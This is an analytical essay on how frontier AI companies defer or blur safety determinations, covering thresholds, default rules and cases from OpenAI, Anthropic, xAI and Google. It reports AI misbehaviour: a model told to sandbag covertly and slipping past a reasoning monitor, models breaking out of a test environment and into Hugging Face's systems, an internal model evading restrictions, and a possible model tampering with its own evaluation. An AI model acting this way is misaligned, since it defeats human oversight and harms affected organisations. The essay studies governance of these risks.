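# Indefinite deferral of safety determinations in frontier AI governance

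## What is a safety determination for an AI model, and what does it mean to defer one?

A safety determination is a recorded decision that a product does or does not meet a stated safety standard. Regulators make such decisions about drugs and chemicals, and since 2023 the companies that build advanced AI have been making them about their own models. Deferring a determination means postponing it, with or without a deadline. Deferral matters mainly because many products are released before the decision is made, so the public uses something that nobody has found to be either safe or unsafe.

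It can be hard to tell whether a developer has made a safety determination or deferred it. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. One question before the release was whether Astra could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI did not test this directly. It used four stand-in tasks, such as predicting how single mutations change a human protein, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For three of the four, it wrote that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult", and it picked preliminary cut-off scores with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed on the safe side of all four cut-offs. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's highest danger level for biology, and released it.

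OpenAI did record a decision, but it rests on cut-offs that the company expects to revise. On the protein task, Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. That margin is fairly wide, so a small error in the cut-off would not matter, but nobody knows how large the error is. With a cut-off of 0.38, the same score would have triggered a warning.

### How safety frameworks work

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Most companies that build such models publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test their models for severe risks and what they do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*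 (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

Most of them follow the same steps. The company picks the routes by which a model might contribute to a catastrophe, usually help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each route, it describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Then it tests the model and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the company adds protections against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any safeguards). If the protections are not ready, the company is supposed to stop.

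Most of the thresholds are written descriptions. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a person. No benchmark measures these descriptions directly, so someone has to choose tests to stand in for them and a score that counts as reaching the threshold. Much of the difficulty in this subject starts with those two choices.

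METR found that all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine define capability thresholds and only nine state conditions for halting a release. Cohere's and NVIDIA's do neither. Without a threshold, there is little stated standard for anyone to apply. METR also noted in the March 2025 edition of the same survey that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, which the thresholds and safeguards are supposed to secure.

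The public learns the results from a system card, the document that a company publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. A determination in a system card can be clear. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly traceable to automation. Readers can dispute the standard or the finding because both are published.

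The developer's own executives usually make the determination. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make what the company calls the "ultimate determination". They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the board. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Executives also answer for launch dates and revenue. Their decisions can still be sound, but how they treat doubtful cases depends a good deal on rules they wrote themselves.

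### The undecided case

A review can end with a finding that the model is safe enough, a finding that it is not, or no finding. When there is no finding, the default rule determines what the company may do. Default permission allows the company to sell or use the model until someone decides against it, while default prohibition bars the company from doing either until someone decides in the model's favor.

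The wording of a commitment often reveals its default. In the excerpts that METR collected, Amazon commits to applying safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold. An inconclusive evaluation does not trigger that duty, which makes this a case of default permission. Meta's promise to stop development similarly applies only once the company has assessed the model as having reached the critical level.

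The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model either to be sufficiently far below the thresholds or to have the stronger safeguards already in place. A model of unknown ability met neither condition, so it was prohibited by default. Anthropic dropped this structure in February 2026. It now publishes periodic risk reports, along with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone.

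OpenAI's rule is harder to classify. The company promises not to deploy models that reach the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Read literally, that covers only models that have reached High, and leaves open what to do when nobody can tell whether a model has. OpenAI has handled such doubts through precautionary treatment, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed that threshold. It applied the High safeguards for biology to Astra on these grounds. It had also treated earlier models as High in biology, including GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026).

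### Why a verdict fails to arrive

Verdicts go missing for at least four reasons, and it is worth keeping them apart because they need different remedies.

Sometimes no accepted measure exists. The stand-in tests for new pathogens are one example, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is another. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists sandbagging among the risks that OpenAI set apart because understanding is limited or evaluation methods are insufficient. The Astra tests suggest that the problem remains. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Because OpenAI ordered the behavior, this is not evidence that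 Astra sandbags on its own. But the company concluded that if the model did try it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Waiting a few more weeks does not close a gap like this unless someone develops a better test in that time.

Unfinished tests are a simpler problem, because the method exists but the evaluators lack time, access or staff. Much of this work is pre-release evaluation, the testing that a developer, a government body or an outside group does before the public can use a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade the systems that monitor it. The institute did not complete the part of the work in which the model acts as an agent, and it noted that limited time had also limited the depth of its analysis. In this case, an extra month might well have produced an answer.

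Tests can also finish without settling whether a model has reached a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions, as it was trained to do. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%, which is above the baseline. OpenAI had to choose between the two scores and used the higher one as a cautious upper bound, which seems to me the right method.

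Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In a note dated February 10, 2026, it determined that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Such a determination is close to saying that the company does not know whether the model crossed the threshold.

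In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the end of the three-month interval in its policy. It lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. Three days is trivial and the reason is fair, but Anthropic could rewrite the deadline it had to meet.

### What happens to the model in the meantime

A company that has not determined whether a model is safe can hold it back, release it with extra safeguards, release it as if it had passed, or combine these options. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is available without the relevant safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic did this because the model was powerful, not because its safety status was in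 doubt, but the same arrangement would work for a model whose status was.

Of these options, only releasing the model as if it had passed makes deferral equivalent to approval, because the same customers get the same product on the same terms as they would after a favorable verdict. If the company holds the model back, customers can't use it at all. If it releases the model with extra safeguards, customers can use it, but not for some tasks that a favorable verdict would unblock.

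A company that holds a model back until its safety review is finished loses sales every week, so it has a strong reason to finish the review. If the company is already selling the model on full terms, it can only lose from a determination, since the best possible outcome is what it has now. Deferring a determination while the model is on sale is arguably worse than approving the model, because nobody has signed a finding that could later turn out to be mistaken.

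Extra safeguards help only if they address the risk that is in doubt. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, does not stop a model from evading its monitors. If a company is unsure whether a model would evade its monitors and releases it with only that filter, it has treated the model as if it had been found safe in that respect.

### Three questions to ask of any regime

The same three questions apply to a company's own policy and to a statute:

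- Who must produce the evidence?
- What may the company do in the meantime?
- What forces an end?

A hypothetical company, Halden, finishes training a model on January 11, 2027. Its framework has a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Outside testers start work on January 18 and need ten weeks, but Halden wants to launch on March 1, when they will be a little over halfway through. In Halden's own tests, the model breaks into three of ten well-defended systems, and the framework does not specify how many would count as crossing the threshold. Whether the model crosses it is therefore undecided, partly because the outside tests are unfinished and partly because the result of Halden's own tests is unclear.

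Suppose first that Halden may sell the model until someone else shows that it is dangerous, and that there is no deadline for doing so. Halden launches on March 1. The testers finish on March 29 and report that the evidence is mixed. No one commissions more tests because no one is required to. A year later, the model is still on sale, or Halden has replaced it with a newer one and the question has lapsed unanswered.

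If the rule instead required Halden to show that the model is below the threshold before launching it, Halden would probably pay for more tests in April and decide how many break-ins count as crossing the threshold, even without a deadline. But a harmless model might sit unused for months, and Halden's executives, who make the determination, would be strongly tempted to set the number higher than three.

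A regime can also grant provisional permission, which lasts for a limited time while a review is completed. Halden might launch its model on March 1 with hacking tasks blocked for everyone except vetted customers. The permission would lapse after August 31, and the model would come off the market, unless Halden had recorded a determination by then. This gives Halden a reason to finish the review after launching. But it works only if someone other than Halden controls the date. Otherwise, Halden's executives could move the deadline to February 28 by editing their own framework, then extend it again in February.

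## What do companies do when a dangerous ability cannot yet be measured?

A company can put off a safety determination without moving any deadline by making a safeguard depend on an ability it cannot measure. OpenAI ended up in this position in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The ability was long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as carrying out a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

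### The GPT-5.3-Codex case

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI gave it three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks where the model had to carry out a whole attack. The model completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and passed OpenAI's cut-offs on all three kinds of test. OpenAI considers passing necessary but not sufficient for High. It concluded that it could not rule High out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

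Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High rating in cybersecurity brings several duties. Most concern hackers who might misuse or steal the model, but one requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives the company's staff, sabotages their research or escapes their control while they are using it.

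OpenAI did not claim to have such safeguards. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitor reviewed activity only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient. It argued instead that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. But just above the note, it wrote that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

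The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the absence of an ability when an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

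California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven.

### Which reading does the text support?

OpenAI set out its cybersecurity rules in a table with columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass monitoring or containment might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. Read line by line, the table supports the Midas Project.

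Still, OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics acknowledged. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so it is natural to match each safeguard to a risk, and the only risk in that row that plainly involves a misaligned model requires long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI proposes to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any tracked area. If a High rating in cybersecurity were enough by itself to require misalignment safeguards, that proposal would add little for cybersecurity, although it would still matter for biology.

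An appendix to the framework lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that it had dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. One claim is that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm, and the suggested proof is a set of evaluations of long-range autonomy. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it is not binding. But it makes OpenAI's position harder to defend, because it treats a lack of autonomy as something OpenAI demonstrates to satisfy the duty, not as a reason the duty never arises. OpenAI could hardly have demonstrated a lack of autonomy without robust evaluations.

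The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible. Even on that account, someone still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the evidence in the system card was mixed. CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's broader tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

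OpenAI may well have been right that the model fell short, but it had not specified how many hours of unaided work, or what kind of task, would have counted as enough. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability also get weaker as models improve. Apollo Research, another outside tester, made this point about GPT-5.3-Codex after the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, compared with 0.66 for the previous Codex model. Those tests were short tasks in which Apollo told the model to commit sabotage, so they do not show that it would do so unprompted or could keep it up for days.

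### Why the duty never begins

In one system card, OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity. It also did not know whether the model had long-range autonomy, but it treated the safeguards for that ability as unnecessary because it had no evidence that the model had it.

OpenAI needed to respond to the hacking results because it had chosen cut-off scores and the model passed them. It had no threshold for TerminalBench, so no score on that test could have required a response.

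When no test can show whether a model has a dangerous ability, the wording of a company's rule determines whether the company must add safeguards. A rule that requires safeguards if the model has the ability works as default permission. In practice, the duty begins only when somebody finds that the model has the ability, so without a test that can support this finding, the company can go on without the safeguards however capable its models become. A rule that requires safeguards unless the company has shown that the model lacks the ability works as default prohibition. The company can't show this with the same poor tests, so it has to add the safeguards to every model the rule covers. OpenAI's clarification of February 2026 moved its rule toward default permission.

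The wording also affects whether anyone builds a better test. A company has a reason to pay for one if it must keep the safeguards until it proves that autonomy is absent. If it can go without them until someone proves autonomy, a good test can only hurt it.

Putting the burden on the company has a drawback. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has said that its strict rules created great pressure to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company under that pressure could adopt an easy test and declare the ability absent, so a stricter default helps only if someone can check the test.

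### The incident of July 2026

People can also discover a model's ability by seeing what it does, which is roughly what happened next. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The main one was an unreleased research model, and another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The models reportedly operated for days without human direction.

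Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had justified the missing safeguards in February by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. He told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had this autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now.

OpenAI's own findings partly support his complaint. The company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. However, it isn't clear that the disputed duty would have required monitoring here, because it covers large-scale internal deployment and these were test runs.

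The incident also started a dispute about OpenAI's highest danger level, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several safety advocates told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to qualify. Johnston agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that "all severity levels" might require deeper flaws than those the model had used, such as flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system.

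OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether its models had met the standard. Its system card for GPT-5.6 had already placed Sol below the highest level. In its August account of the incident, OpenAI described what the unreleased model had done without classifying it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated that model by September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the unreleased model never received the designation. OpenAI now seems to have little reason to go back and decide whether that model met the standard.

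OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required. It paused certain training runs for two weeks to strengthen its defenses, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. While it lasts, a pause without a determination can be as safe as a pause with one, but outsiders had no stated standard for judging whether the company was right to resume.

### Thresholds without a test

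Long-range autonomy had no threshold partly because of how OpenAI sorts dangers. A danger gets High or Critical levels only if it belongs to a tracked category, and to be tracked it must meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. Dangers that fall short but still seem serious go into what OpenAI calls research categories. There were five of these in April 2025:

- long-range autonomy
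- sandbagging
- autonomous replication, which means surviving and spreading without human help
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

For dangerous abilities that cannot yet be measured, OpenAI promises to study the danger, develop ways of measuring it and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its framework lists "potential" responses instead of thresholds. Some of these responses are useful even when measurement is poor. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on tests, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

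OpenAI had previously tracked autonomy as part of a broader category, but moved it to a lower level because its account of the danger was not mature enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that OpenAI needed to track it at the top level. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new categories but raised the concern that models would undermine their safeguards in ways that might be hard to notice.

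OpenAI can reasonably keep a list of research topics for immature ideas, but the list becomes a problem when a duty in a tracked category depends on an item from it. On OpenAI's reading, the misalignment safeguards for cybersecurity were required only after a finding of long-range autonomy, which the company had left on the research list as not ready for the scrutiny given to tracked categories.

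In its February note, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. The system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, from March and April, each had a section on misalignment and internal deployment. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under the California law. This document covers autonomy under the heading of loss of control. A model is in the middle of three tiers if it is broadly equivalent to an expert working on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts and works alone for extended periods.

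OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself, and attaches no particular test or safeguard to any of them. This would make test results hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI told a model to underperform secretly, and its monitor missed most of the cases. The result would seem to bear on whether the model belongs in the middle tier, but nobody outside the company could tell how much it counted, or what OpenAI would have to do if the model did belong there. OpenAI has a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but applying it to loss of control requires an estimate of the risk, and the tiers provide little basis for one.

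### A threshold declared not to apply

Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, had a test and a limit, but released a model that scored above the limit. According to Gallagher, the framework that xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

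This argument has some merit, because a coding tool gets fewer of the questions on which a chatbot might mislead the public. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, including whether its code passed the tests, and a developer who believes a false report may deploy broken or unsafe software. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. If xAI thought coding models needed a different limit, it could have set one in the framework a week earlier.

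According to the Midas Project, Google did something similar with a duty to test. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. Google later said that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

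Still, xAI's threshold was easier to check than OpenAI's treatment of autonomy. Anyone can compare 71.9 with 50 and see that xAI made an exception. OpenAI's critics had to argue about the columns of a table, and even then they could not say whether the model had the ability in question. A precise limit makes a company's decision to ignore it much easier to notice and challenge, though it does not prevent that decision.

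### The case for publishing unfinished thresholds

Companies have good reasons to publish a threshold before they can test whether a model has reached it. Otherwise they would usually have to leave the danger out of the framework until the science is ready, which could take years. Naming the danger gives researchers a target and critics something to cite. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of missing safeguards only because OpenAI had promised them in writing. If every unfinished threshold led to a legal complaint, companies would probably commit to less in writing.

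A company can also do damage by setting a cut-off before it understands an ability, because it may get a reassuring result that means very little and then feel free to stop investigating.

OpenAI also argues that some dangers become measurable only when people use a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model got around restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

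This is progress toward measuring long-range autonomy, and waiting would not have produced it. But it depended on use that was limited, monitored and easy to stop. OpenAI published the account on July 20, 2026. The next day, it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had run without the same monitoring.

Although these arguments justify publishing an unfinished threshold, they do not justify delaying a safeguard until the threshold is finished, because a company can tie the safeguard to something it can already assess. OpenAI did this in August 2026, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and during evaluations with tools. On August 7, it concluded that it could not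 rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a substantial amount, but OpenAI can tell when monitoring is required without measuring long-range autonomy.

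## What happens when the tests are run and the result is unclear?

A company can set a threshold, finish its tests, and still not know whether its model has passed the threshold. Anthropic said in February 2026, when explaining why it was rewriting its safety framework, that in some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example.

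### The zone of ambiguity in biology

The biology tests that a company can run quickly are mostly exams, with questions about laboratory methods or short problems to solve on a computer. A model that fails them probably can't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's models now pass most of them, so the company can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low. It can't use them to argue that the risk is high either, because a model that does well in an exam may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Finding out whether the model helps requires a study of beginners doing laboratory work with it.

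Anthropic said it had supported an extensive trial of this kind. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published that same month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund that trial.

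Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

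The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

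Too few people finished for these numbers to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubling at these low rates would have required more than 400 people in each group.

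The trial did narrow the possibilities. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the success rate) to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple an average beginner's chances, but they might have doubled them. The researchers also pointed out that there is no consensus on how much help counts as meaningful, yet OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on that judgment.

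While the trial was still running, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When the results appeared on February 18, 2026, Anthropic was already selling Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warned against using their findings to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Quicker studies can suggest a larger and much more certain effect than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, they scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. A company that relied on this study would conclude that AI helps beginners a great deal. The laboratory trial is more realistic, but its results go out of date sooner.

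### Treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold

The main alternative to releasing a model without a verdict is precautionary treatment. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

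Precautionary treatment lets a company settle which safeguards apply without waiting for a trial. It also leaves the company little to gain by arguing that a borderline score is a pass. If the precaution turns out to be unnecessary, the filters will have blocked some biologists' questions and cost money to run. Anthropic reported that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

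Whether the safeguards are good enough is a separate question. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an automated tester got the model to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into an Excel spreadsheet. This kind of misuse was much rarer or absent in text-only conversations. Anthropic concluded that its safety training probably works less well when a model operates desktop software. The filters are a separate layer of protection, so the result does not prove that a customer could have done the same. But Claude Opus 4.5, which was already on sale under ASL-3, had a similar weakness.

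Precautionary treatment also depends on having safeguards to apply. Anthropic's next threshold for these weapons, CBRN-4, concerns a model that could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons program to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, and in February 2026 it acknowledged that a single company might be unable to implement the ones it had in mind. Anthropic needed an actual determination for this threshold, because an instruction to treat the model as if it had crossed would have given staff little guidance on what to do.

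The evidence on Opus 4.6 was mixed. It was the first Claude model to pass the cut-offs on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks. It also beat the human expert baseline on another set of problems. On questions about unusual biological engineering, it scored 60%, while biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic gave that result little weight because it did not know what score should count as passing.

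In another trial, by contrast, PhD-level experts wrote laboratory protocols for a difficult virology task and made more critical errors with the newer model. Those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days to finish and the earlier group had four, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

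Anthropic also had regarded an average below 4.5 critical errors in this trial as an important warning. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8, which it considered closer to the difficulties people would meet in a real laboratory. Neither model got below 4.5, so the change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6. But a later model can now become considerably more helpful before its result counts as an important warning.

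Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty". This was partly because the company has limited access to information about state weapons programs, which better tests of the model would not provide. Without that information, it doesn't know which kinds of help would matter most to those programs.

Anthropic also found that its uncertainty weakened its case for action by others. It had hoped that when a threshold was crossed, it could show governments and competitors its evidence and ask them to act too. A company can add filters to its own product because of a suspicion, but it will have a hard time persuading a legislature or a rival to act on one.

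### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic found it harder to assess whether a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy, a model crossed this threshold if it could do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. As an early warning, the company had built a set of automated tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. A low score would show that a model was below the threshold, but a high score would not settle whether it had crossed, because a junior researcher also has to handle vague assignments for weeks and work with colleagues.

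Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the cut-offs on these tasks in November 2025. Anthropic therefore asked 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool, whether the model could fully automate an entry-level research job, and none believed it could. Anthropic agreed, and predicted that the model would lose coherence over several weeks and investigate and communicate less well than a junior colleague. But the company was already warning that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder. The tests could no longer easily settle the question, so the answer depended mostly on judgment.

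With Opus 4.6, three months later, the automated tasks were nearly useless as evidence. On one of them, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, above the cut-off of 300 times that Anthropic took to represent 40 hours of work by a human expert. The model needed experimental software around it to get this score, and it did less than half as well with Anthropic's standard setup. So the model's tools may have partly held it back, and other people could improve those tools after the release.

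The verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. This time Anthropic deliberately included people who were not power users. It asked them whether, with three months of work on tools and setup, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, for example that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with human help. Some of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and others became more pessimistic after reconsidering. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 out of 16.

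It was reasonable to check answers that seemed inconsistent. But Anthropic described following up only with people whose answers suggested that the model was near or over the threshold, and some of the other eleven may have misread the question too. People may also find it awkward to repeat an inconvenient answer when their employer asks again. Still, the original answers would probably not have changed the verdict. Anthropic expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most of its research areas, and five out of 16 is some way short of that. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would be enough.

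Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyze the results. A model with bad intentions could in principle have tampered with its own evaluation. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign of such intentions, but it expected the problem to grow as models improve and staff accept code they do not fully understand.

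Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said the result fell in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear. It said the case for this conclusion was more tenuous than for any earlier model.

Anthropic had also taken a precaution when it released Opus 4.5. It promised that, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, it would argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. The policy required this argument and ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, if a model crossed the threshold. The promise applied whether or not anyone had decided that a model could replace a researcher, and Anthropic said openly that this would keep it in compliance without "difficult calls about edge cases".

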